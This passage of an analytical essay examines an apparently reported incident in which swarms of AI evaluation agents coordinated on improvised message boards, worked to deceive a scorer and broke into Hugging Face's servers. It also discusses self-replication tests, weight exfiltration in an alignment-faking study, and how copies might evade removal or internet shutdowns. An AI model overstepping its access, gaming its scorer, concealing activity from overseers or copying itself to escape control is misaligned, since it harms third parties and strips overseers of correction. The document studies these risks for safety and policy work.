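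The agent's behaviour in the attack is closer to Mythos 5's determination to finish its assignment than to the simple takeover story. The attack shows that an agent with a modest goal can break into another company's servers while pursuing it.

### Rules and knowledge that outlasted their authors

The agents developed their own organisation as they worked, without anyone at OpenAI designing it. It had owners for particular jobs and messages such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop others from interfering. In one team, the owner of a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to replace the file. The teammate checked what another agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file when no one objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate for taking over.

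Other attempts at coordination failed. One agent proposed a riskier action and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. On 13 July an agent accidentally impersonated another, and agents began to sign important messages cryptographically to prove who sent them. By the end of the day, nineteen agents had sent 429 signed messages, though at least one recipient seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

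The history of the agents' mailboxes partly supports both models. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently without knowing about the first. We would expect copies of one AI model to invent the same thing independently when they face the same problem. But mailboxes became a convention only because other agents saw one and copied it.

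Knowledge also passed between agents. The founder's notes let PHASEONE continue work that it had not started, and other agents also passed on what they knew as their runs were ending. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the company's systems and used it to regain administrator access to the software store. This is the best evidence in the incident for the diffuse-system model. The later model had received different training in the final stages, which shape much of a model's behaviour, and it could use the earlier agents' work without inheriting their goals.

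It is less clear whether the process could survive the loss of any part. Agents had been leaving messages in the software store since May. OpenAI accidentally erased that message board when it rebuilt the store in early July, but the agents had a new one by 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed. This recovery looks like an agent-agnostic process. But OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the research model's training runs. If training had taught the model to look for such channels, its instances would keep building them wherever they ran, and correcting that one model might end the practice.

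The sudden stop on 12 July was almost a test of whether the group needed its leaders. The attack's most important coordinators were all gone by early that morning. Activity fell sharply, although another agent was coordinating work by 13 July. But activity might have fallen even if JAN183411 had kept running, because many ordinary agents had also stopped and the attack had produced little that would help anyone deceive the scorer.

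### Whether the agents acted as one

Many agents on the board risked their own tasks to help the group, as we might expect from the parts of a single agent. Some experiments could work only if an agent was willing to ruin its own run, and agents with little budget left often volunteered. Some arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted their work and stopped running, so they would never see the result. A dozen or more agents seem to have offered ideas or files to one such volunteer, whose final message revealed part of the command that ran the scorer.

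An agent called KAM1196A had promised to take part in an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, saying the information would "save hundreds". KAM1196A wrote that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining budget, but that fairness meant going ahead, and concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice." The investigators could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

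Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off, but these agents accepted the end of their own runs. Bostrom's account of copies might explain this, if the agents cared only about a shared goal. Another, less dramatic explanation is that many volunteers had already seen the flag for their task and believed the scorer would fail them for it, so they thought they had almost nothing to lose. The agent that proposed the scheme to gather information about the scorer had set up its own version, but removed it minutes before submitting because the risk to its task seemed too high.

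PHASEONE assigned agents to find volunteers and persuade them, which would have been unnecessary if they had all been parts of a single agent. Persuasion, promises and pressure are ways of getting separate agents to cooperate. On the other hand, Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that left the shared work to others while pursuing only their own tasks, and they found very few explicit trades. Most agents freely shared what they learned, even when it did nothing for their own score. By List and Pettit's standard, parts of the board were becoming group agents, such as the team that restored the board's file, but the board as a whole had no reliable way of making decisions.

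The agents also differed in their moral judgements. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the activity against Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out of it. OpenAI reports that some agents walked away, and quotes one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Agent 38148C, which had found the credentials and opened access to the servers, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The agent that had proposed the email accepted the veto.

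But refusals were rare. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in it. One gave its reasons as "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that paused because the code it was about to run was unauthorised, then carried on after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Testing the agent that paused on its own might have shown its hesitation but not that it would carry on when another agent pressed it.

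No agent told a human what was happening. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead. This weakens the hope that loyal copies would expose disloyal ones, since even the agents that refused to take part didn't alert a human. The evaluation had given them no obvious channel for reporting, so it would be worth testing whether agents would report if they had one.

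### A society, a single AI or a security failure

Commentators have disagreed about what kind of thing carried out the attack. The essayist Venkatesh Rao describes a dispute between people who saw the beginnings of a machine civilisation and people who saw an ordinary failure of computer security.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of three successive "AI civilisations". Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, called this framing anthropomorphic. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026), models communicate in English because of how developers build them, which made the message board look eerily like people talking. "Civilisation" draws attention to the agents' conventions and inherited knowledge, but it overstates several days of work by agents that were mostly trying to pass a test.

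The blog Policy Tensor made a similar claim in more political terms, describing an "agent society" that nobody can control at the level of the model. The technology writer Azeem Azhar replied that one AI was running as many instances. Azhar's view fits the fact that 95 per cent of the attackers had the same weights and that nearly every agent on the board joined once the attack was under way. It fits less well with the arguments between instances, or with a different model picking up the earlier agents' work on 19 July.

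OpenAI's later tests suggest that control can operate at both of these levels. The agents in the attack ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. In the tests, adding the standing instructions and surrounding software from those products could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also plans to train models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This would change the model in order to alter how the society behaves. Nobody has yet shown that either measure would still work with a thousand agents urging each other on.

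*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026, with Harry Law) uses "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that can't be predicted from how each agent was separately aligned. In its opening example, a hundred fishing boats hear that there are whales ahead. Ninety turn back, but the ten that carry on come home with a catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time. The attack on Hugging Face supports the general point, because Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved things together that even a long-running agent probably could not have achieved alone. Unlike the boats, though, the agents were not competing with each other, and they shared most of what they obtained.

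Agents that share a channel might also come to share a goal. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, worries that improvised communication makes it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals of their own. OpenAI observed an early form of this when some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and started gathering access and credentials for the collective. Several called the collective a "swarm". *When Models Identify as a Swarm* argues that the word deserves attention because a model's idea of what it is matters, and people associate swarms with destructive behaviour as well as collective intelligence.

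Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks that talk of machine intent is a distraction. In her view, the company neglected basic engineering that would have prevented the attack, and blaming autonomous models helps it avoid responsibility. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, also calls the explanation for the swarm "relatively mundane". There is good evidence that OpenAI could have prevented the attack. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

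We can't tell from any of this whether to model the attackers as agents. A bank that leaves its vault open is negligent, but the police still need to know what the robbers want. The technology newsletter Platformer similarly argues that AI companies can be responsible for what their models do without fully controlling them.

Archer (2026), writing with Nobel Suhendra, offers a more philosophical denial in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*. They argue that a truly general intelligence would question an instruction once the world had made it absurd, but that language models can't because they are "plot extenders" that continue whatever story their context has begun. This plausibly describes the agent that carried on because its peers were doing so. It explains less well why other agents withdrew, unless refusing was just another familiar way to continue the story. In any case, Dennett's test does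 not require an agent to take responsibility for its plans. By contrast, a passage quoted by a reader of Astral Codex Ten calls the incident a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "rogue". The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the same agents rogue because they broke into another company's network without any human's knowledge or approval. The article adds that the model's weights never left OpenAI's computers. Patel, quoted in Platformer, doubts that agents copied their weights elsewhere after 12 July, but thinks the public evidence doesn't rule it out.

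All these readings depend on one developer's evaluation, in which nearly every attacker ran the same model. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, so the behaviour is probably not limited to OpenAI's agents. But the agents on this board had similar training and problems, and they often immediately understood each other's cryptic messages. Agents from rival companies might find it harder to cooperate and be less willing to give up their own runs for each other.

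## Whether a widely spread AI could be removed

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. Under either model, an AI might spread too far to be stopped this way. An agent might copy itself across the internet to avoid shutdown, or people might build the technology into everything.

A widely spread AI could be hard to remove because some copies survive a search, because somebody can rebuild it from published weights and methods, or because it runs services that people can't do without. Each obstacle needs its own remedy. A better search finds more running copies, but it won't find weights saved on a private hard drive, and it won't help if the government is afraid to order a shutdown because people need those services.

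The difficulty also depends on whether people want to remove one harmful population of agents, which is like ending a disease outbreak, or AI in general, which would be more like giving up electricity.

### The odds of finding every copy

Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI are running around the world, and defenders have a 99.9 per cent chance of removing each one. If success with one copy has no bearing on success with another, the chance of removing them all is

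0.999^1,000 = 0.37

The defenders therefore fail 63 per cent of the time, usually because they miss one or two copies. Larger populations are much harder to remove completely.

| Number of copies | Chance of removing all, at 99.9% per copy | Chance of removing all, at 99.999% per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% |

Few real clean-ups are that reliable, so if removal means deleting every copy, a large population is close to permanent. But a surviving copy matters only if it does harm or makes more copies. One forgotten copy on an office server could run for years without affecting anyone.

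### When copies make more copies

Let R be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before defenders remove it. If R is 1 or less, the population eventually dies out, except when every copy makes exactly one new copy. Defenders therefore don't have to find every copy at once. If R is 0.9, for example, a copy and all its descendants will total ten on average.

If R is above 1, a line of copies can still die out by luck, because its first few members may fail to reproduce. Call the chance of this q. A copy that makes k successors leaves no lasting line only if all k of their lines die out, which has probability q^k. Suppose the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for events that happen independently at a steady rate. Averaging over every possible k then gives

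q = e^(R(q − 1))

The answer is the smallest q that satisfies this equation. For an R of 1.5, it is 0.42.

| R | Chance that one copy's line dies out | Chance that ten copies' lines all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 82% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.00001% |

An AI that has just escaped might disappear without any special effort to remove it, but one with ten copies almost never would, so defenders gain a great deal by acting while only one or two copies exist.

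Defenders can also reduce R, which is roughly the number of copies an instance makes per day multiplied by the number of days it lasts. If R is 1.5 and defenders learn to find copies in half the time, R falls to 0.75 and the population dies out. R will also fall as the AI runs out of vulnerable machines.

This calculation assumes that the copies, like germs, don't change their behaviour in response to efforts to remove them, but a goal-directed agent might. It could stop copying itself while defenders were looking, or leave a few instances idle for a year. Defenders who measured R during the quiet period would wrongly believe they had succeeded.

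### What the copies have in common

The 37 per cent figure assumes that defenders deal with each copy separately. In practice, many copies would share a cloud provider, a type of chip or a flaw in their software, and defenders could remove them together. In the table below, the chance of removing any given copy stays at 99.9 per cent and only the grouping changes.

| Where the 1,000 copies run | Chance of removing all | What a failure usually leaves |
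|---|---|---|
| On 1,000 unconnected machines | 37% | One or two copies |
| With ten providers, 100 copies each | 99% | 100 copies |
| With one provider | 99.9% | 1,000 copies |

In every row, the average number of survivors is one. Grouping makes complete removal far more likely but makes the rare failures worse.

A fault in shared software can disable millions of machines. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody could have switched off that many computers one at a time, but a single update reached them all because they ran the same program.

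Copies of an AI model may be even more alike. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that copying a weight file reproduces it exactly, so the copies have no inherited differences for natural selection to act on. Some bacteria survive an antibiotic because they happen to carry a protective mutation, but identical weight files have no such variation, so they all share the same flaws.

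A model could get variation by training its offspring instead of copying itself. Hintze had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 write a 1,791-byte program that trains a very small network to reproduce the program. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation in the other 17 was fatal because it broke the code. When the program also contained comments, which computers ignore, a harmless mutation survived and passed to later generations.

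Teaching a child model took billions of tokens and days of computing even for one of the smallest pre-trained language models, and the child acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. Hintze concludes that large models can't feasibly reproduce this way for now. Copying the weights and then training the copy a little further would take less computing, but Hintze discusses this method without testing it.

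Agents with identical weights can still behave differently. An agent can notice that one approach has failed and try another, so a population could adapt within hours without any change to its weights. Defenders would do better to look for shared weaknesses that the agents can't overcome by reasoning, such as their need for chips.

Defenders also depend on shared systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same communications or infrastructure. A clean-up team that communicates through a cloud provider will have trouble coordinating if it has to shut that provider down.

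### Worms and botnets that outlived their takedowns

Ordinary malicious software has already survived determined efforts to remove it. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another, and a botnet is a group of infected machines that an operator controls.

The Conficker worm began to spread in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited, and infected millions of computers. Security companies and researchers formed a coalition that blocked the web addresses from which infected machines tried to download instructions. This cut off the operators but didn't remove the worm. A decade later it was still on hundreds of thousands of machines, though it did little harm because nobody was directing it.

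Police removed nearly all copies of the Emotet botnet's program in 2021. Investigators from eight countries seized its servers in January, and in April they used the botnet's own update system to delete the program from infected computers. But people who knew how to run Emotet were still free to restart it, and by November it was spreading again with help from another botnet, TrickBot.

The Mirai malware took over home cameras and routers in 2016. Restarting a camera erased it from memory, but a camera that kept its factory password could be reinfected within minutes. One of Mirai's three creators published its code that autumn. All three pleaded guilty the following year, but other people have kept releasing new versions.

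These cases support the claim that widely spread software is hard to eliminate, but they also show that eliminating it isn't always necessary. The surviving copies of Conficker were only a nuisance once they had lost their operators. Emotet and Mirai came back because people rebuilt them. An AI capable of planning might do the operator's job itself, in which case cutting off its human controllers would achieve much less. It would also be much bigger than an ordinary worm, which takes up less space than a typical photograph. The weights of one mid-sized open model fill about 119 gigabytes.

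### How well current models copy themselves

In the best recent test, Palisade Research told AI agents to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The open-weight models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models can't access their own, so they copied the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused.

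| Model | Weights it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |

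The copies could also replicate themselves. Starting from a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy broke into the next machine without human help. The last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

Air and colleagues made the targets easy. Each server had one planted weakness, no other defences, and the powerful graphics chips (GPUs) that the model needed, and the agent was given the server's address in its instructions. The researchers think finding suitable servers would be the main obstacle on the real internet, because few machines there both have such chips and can be broken into.

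Air and colleagues put each replication at 30 to 60 minutes, and cite ten days as the time a typical company takes to detect an intruder. A copy that tried once an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts. We assume, as a guess, that one attempt in a hundred reaches a server as weak as those in the test. At Qwen3.5-122B's success rate of 19 per cent, R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is 240 × 0.01 × 0.19, or about 0.5, and the population dies out. At Opus 4.6's rate of 81 per cent, R is about 1.9 and the population grows. The best score in the test rose enough within nine months to change the outcome. Defenders could bring R back below 1 by detecting intruders in five days instead of ten.

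Refusals would also slow the spread. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 per cent of its runs against the first server and 78 per cent against the third, but never against the second. Refusals this erratic can't be relied on, and anyone with an open model's weights can train them away.

By October 2026 Anthropic was warning that small models might be only months from being able to replicate on household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. Reuters also reports that the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests with some security steps removed, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to finish it. If smaller models catch up, the shortage of suitable servers will protect people much less.

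All of this concerns what models can do when told to. There is less evidence that they would copy themselves on their own initiative. Air and colleagues report that models' success rate in AISI's simplified tests of replication across computers rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but that no model attempted it spontaneously. They also cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues on Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents which indicated that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, the model tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. The discrete-agent model predicts this behaviour, though the researchers had created the threat that prompted it.

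### Amodei's forecast and the price of computing

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay about swarms like the one that attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in six months to a year swarms might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*), and he thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He made the forecast as part of a call to slow AI development immediately (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*). It covers March to September 2027, so it cannot be checked yet.

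In Sabin (2026), *The agents that could take over the internet — or not*, several security experts disputed the idea that AI agents could take over the internet. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it consists of many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions leave out the steps between the idea and reality.

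Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, made the most specific objection. He said an AI swarm's need for models and computing power is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A traditional botnet runs on hijacked devices at almost no cost to its operator. A company that provides a commercial model can monitor a swarm using it and cut it off, while a swarm using an open model needs chips that somebody has to pay for.

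Renting machines on a large scale would be expensive. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour. A thousand such machines would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day, which a criminal gang could afford for a while. A million would cost $24 million to $48 million a day.

A swarm could steal computing power instead of paying for it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that runs open models on the machines it infects, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing and no AI company can stop it by refusing service. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers ran fifteen week-long experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines, in which the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines and reached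 up to seven generations. It also exploited three flaws made public after its model's training ended.

That weakens Lee's argument about cost but not his argument about a leash. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and most of the world's devices can't run a capable model. In Guan and colleagues' design, infected machines with GPUs can do the reasoning for copies on machines without them. If 20 of 1,000 infected machines did the reasoning for the rest, defenders who found and disabled those 20 could leave the other 980 with nothing to direct them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that ordinary measures, such as dividing a network into sections, fixing known flaws and cancelling stolen passwords, still block the worm's routes.

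Amodei's botnet might not need a model on every device. Sabin reports that researchers at Calif used AI to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread automatically to their contacts. Such a worm needs no more computing power than Conficker did. A swarm could write and release such programs, and would then need chips only to run itself. If defenders shut down the swarm, the devices would stay infected, but they would be much like Conficker's after its operators lost contact with them.

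A swarm could also be dangerous without taking over the entire internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, and that they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. The critics make a good case that a swarm would struggle to control everything, but they say less about how long a smaller swarm could last.

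### Rebuilding from what is already public

Shutting down every running copy of an AI would still leave the stored files. A file that nobody is running uses no power and sends no traffic, so defenders would have nothing to detect. If 100,000 people had downloaded an open model's weights and officials had a 99.99 per cent chance of finding and deleting each copy, the chance of deleting them all would be about 0.005 per cent.

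Public weights can also help an AI spread. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent needed weights for its new copy and downloaded them from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested this. An AI that did the same could recover from losing all but one of its machines, as long as the weights were still available to download.

Restoring a model doesn't restore the agent, however, because a fresh download has none of the agent's instructions or history. Someone who downloaded the weights after a disaster would have a model with the same abilities, but would not bring back the agent's plan unless the plan came from the weights or someone had saved the agent's records.

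Rebuilding a system whose weights are secret depends on know-how. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether leading coding agents can recreate specialised biology tools from partial descriptions. Some developers withhold details to prevent misuse, and this protection would weaken if agents could fill in the gaps. A small group might recreate a narrow tool in secret, but it could hardly do the same with a frontier model, because training one also requires a great many chips.

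Of the obstacles to removal, rebuilding best fits the diffuse-system model. Mirai stayed in use after its authors stopped committing crimes because other people wanted what it could do, and people would bring back a profitable AI service that a government had banned for the same reason. Neither case requires an AI that wants to survive. But if demand brings a system back, deleting copies is the wrong remedy, and officials would have to deal with the people who want it.

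### Switching off what people depend on

The other obstacles matter only if people decide to remove the AI, and they might not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes an organisation that still has the legal authority and physical access to stop a system, but has no other way to do the system's work, so stopping it becomes harder every year.

Suppose an AI system handles payments and hospital supplies for a whole country. Switching it off would cost $50 billion a day, and a disaster caused by leaving it on would cost $1 trillion. An official who compares expected losses would switch it off only if the chance of a disaster that day were above 5 per cent. If banks and hospitals had tested backups that reduced the cost of a shutdown to $5 billion a day, that threshold would fall to 0.5 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how dependence can delay a shutdown that is technically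 easy.

Delay is harmful because a shutdown can't undo what has already happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that once other people and systems have acted on the output of a problem's source, stopping that source may leave the earlier effects in place. Automatic limits can help by halting a system at the first warning sign, before anyone understands the cause.

The article argues that being distributed does not by itself make a network uncontrollable. It suggests that people's ability to intervene depends on six things: whether they can locate the harmful process, observe what it does, isolate its parts, and get the authority to act; how much society depends on it; and whether independent backups exist. The number of places where the system runs is not on the list, although running in many places makes a process harder to locate and isolate. The article doesn't measure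 any of the six, so it can't show how close today's systems are to the point where people could no longer intervene.

Dependence on AI would usually make AI in general harder to remove than any particular system, since customers can often switch to another supplier. Officials could then remove a harmful system with little disruption, unless its replacement had the same flaw.

### Three last resorts

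If an AI had spread worldwide and was about to cause a catastrophe, a government might consider measures it would otherwise rule out. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach. Vermeer also worked on the RAND crisis exercise that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*.

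One option for removing a widely spread AI is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Their electromagnetic pulses can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Even then, a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be similarly well protected.

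The power grid, which people also depend on, might suffer more than the chips. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and respond in kind. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but it would stop banks, emergency services and much else. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

| Method | Main difficulty | How an AI might get round it |
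|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system that routes traffic between networks | Most of the largest network operators are probably outside the United States | Set up its own routes through smaller networks |
| Shut down the root of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Twelve organisations run it, three of them outside the United States, and stored records would keep many sites reachable for about a day | Use the numerical addresses directly |
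| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables | Use satellites and private cables |

Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but none of these methods deletes any copies of the AI. In the earlier arithmetic, a shutdown lowers R while it lasts, and defenders would have to find the copies during that time without using the internet.

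The remaining option is to fight AI with specialised AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that spread through computer networks and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI that finds its copies and erases them. The hunters might need as much independence as their target to beat it, which could make them just as hard to control. But their makers could give them whole data centres, a large advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal its computing power. Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than the others, but calls it highly speculative.

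He also suggests combining the options. For instance, specialised AI could remove most copies, and an internet shutdown could then stop the rest from spreading. Overall, he judges that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread around the world, so preventing such spread is very important.

His conclusion is narrower than the claim that a widespread AI can't be removed. He assumed an extreme opponent that could survive without human maintenance, and he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres. He also left out anything that would require long negotiations with other countries, but noted that countries could do much more together if they had planned beforehand. If 30 large cloud providers had rehearsed removing a harmful model without nuclear explosions, and each had a 99 per cent chance of success, all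 30 would succeed about 74 per cent of the time.

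## What each model implies for safety work and policy

Vermeer's last resorts would be unreliable against an AI that had already spread around the world, so most safety work has to come earlier. On the discrete-agent model, developers would work on individual systems before release, training each one to have acceptable goals, testing whether it deceives its overseers, and keeping it isolated until they had seen the results. On the diffuse-system model, much of the danger appears only after release, when many systems interact. Safety work therefore shifts to setting rules for those interactions, monitoring populations of agents, and keeping hospitals and banks running when something goes wrong.

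### Preventing one system or withstanding many accidents

Some people who fear a single hostile AI want to stop anyone from building it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has proposed an international agreement to do this. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would cover computing clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which leaves out most household and personal use. A council, at first just the United States and China, would approve inspections by unanimous vote. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the creation of even one superintelligence by a country outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Such limits make sense if one system would be enough to cause a catastrophe. On the diffuse-system model, they would help less directly,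 by limiting how capable the parts could become.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, because failures combine in ways nobody can foresee. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, Jackson (2026) expects AI agents to make such accidents more common, because businesses are adding them to systems that are already complex. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey that found only one in five companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

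Jackson concludes that how people deploy AI matters more than how developers build it, and that resilience can be a competitive advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $40 billion to accidents. A more cautious country that gains $80 billion and loses $10 billion ends up $10 billion better off. Resilience would also help against a hostile agent, since a hospital that can work for a week without AI can survive either an accident or an attack, but the agent can attack again after the hospital recovers.

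### Four layers of protection for a population of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* makes some of the most detailed proposals for a world of many interacting agents. It proposes that the agents trade services in a controlled market with four layers of protection.

| Layer | Examples of measures | What they should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled links to the outside world, identities tied to legal owners, automatic pauses | Escapes, untraceable harm and failures that spread too fast for people to react |
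| Baseline agent safety | Alignment, reliable shutdown, resistance to malicious text | Agents that are unsafe, easy to hijack or hard to stop |
| Monitoring and oversight | Live tracking of risks, trained human overseers, attacks by testers | Collusion, new kinds of failure and general ability that emerges unnoticed |
| Regulation | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international standards | Owners who avoid responsibility, domination by one group and safe havens for dangerous agents |

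Market design would set the terms on which agents deal with each other. Agents would work in a sandbox, where operators define and monitor every channel to the outside. Each agent, and any agent it created, would have a cryptographic identity tied to a verified owner. In Arbel and colleagues' story about the home network, the FBI would have known from this identity who owned the Claude build that approved the connection. Logs that nobody can alter would help investigators trace a harm back through a chain of agents to the decision that started it.

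Charges would discourage agents from burdening others. For example, one agent might fill a shared database with summaries that are 95 per cent the same as existing entries. This would make everyone else's searches more expensive and less accurate, so the agent would pay a high fee, while an agent that added new and verifiable information would pay little. If market activity surged, circuit breakers could slow particular agents down or, in an emergency, pause all non-essential activity.

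Baseline agent safety is the layer closest to ordinary safety work under the discrete-agent model, because each agent has to meet a minimum standard before it can enter the market. Shutting down an agent is harder in a group, since it may have passed some of its work to others, and overseers would have to track those subtasks to stop them too. Agents would also need protection from malicious text. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction for a shopping agent to send its user's card number to a stranger. A system called CaMeL restricts where information can go, so it could block the transfer even if the instruction fooled the agent.

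Monitoring is for problems that the other safeguards miss. Software would look for groups of agents that were gathering resources, coordinating more closely and suddenly solving harder problems. Testers would attack whole groups of agents as well as single ones. An agent that knew 1,000 transactions a minute would trigger an investigation could stop at 999, so Tomašev and colleagues want the triggers to change and to stay secret from the agents.

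One proposal is to model regulation on corporate law, which can hold a company liable for what its employees do together. Courts could hold a collective of agents liable in a similar way. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents and refuse to cover agents without adequate controls, which would keep those agents out of the market.

#### Why the layers need to fail separately

The framework depends on the layers having different weaknesses. If each of the four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, and the misses are independent, all four will miss only one event in 10,000. But if every layer relies on AI checkers adapted from one base model, a shared blind spot covering one event in a hundred would cause all four to miss about a hundred times as many. Operators could reduce this risk by using different models, and people, for different checks.

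#### What companies have tried

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are not fully developed. Baseline agent safety is the most advanced layer, since developers routinely train models on human preferences and test them before release. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since the 1980s, but not to control a population of AI agents. Audit standards are newer, and the startup AIUC released one in 2025 with input from AI companies and more than 250 Fortune 500 executives, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

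Companies have also tried to isolate agents during tests, but the isolation has failed several times. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. A market sandbox would be harder to seal than a test, because its agents are useful only if their work can affect the outside world. People could check important actions before they took effect, but a large population of agents might produce too many to check.

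Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a population of agents might still be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can see transactions more easily than a model's reasoning. But this holds only if agents use monitored channels, and the agents in the July attack improvised their own. The market's central registers and controls would also be a target, since any company or group of agents that captured them could switch off the safeguards.

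### The Robot Insurgency exercise

An official in a crisis might have to choose a response before knowing which model fits. Smith and colleagues explored this problem in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which they ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025 and published that October. Each session had different participants, 50 in all, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. They spent two hours playing senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president.

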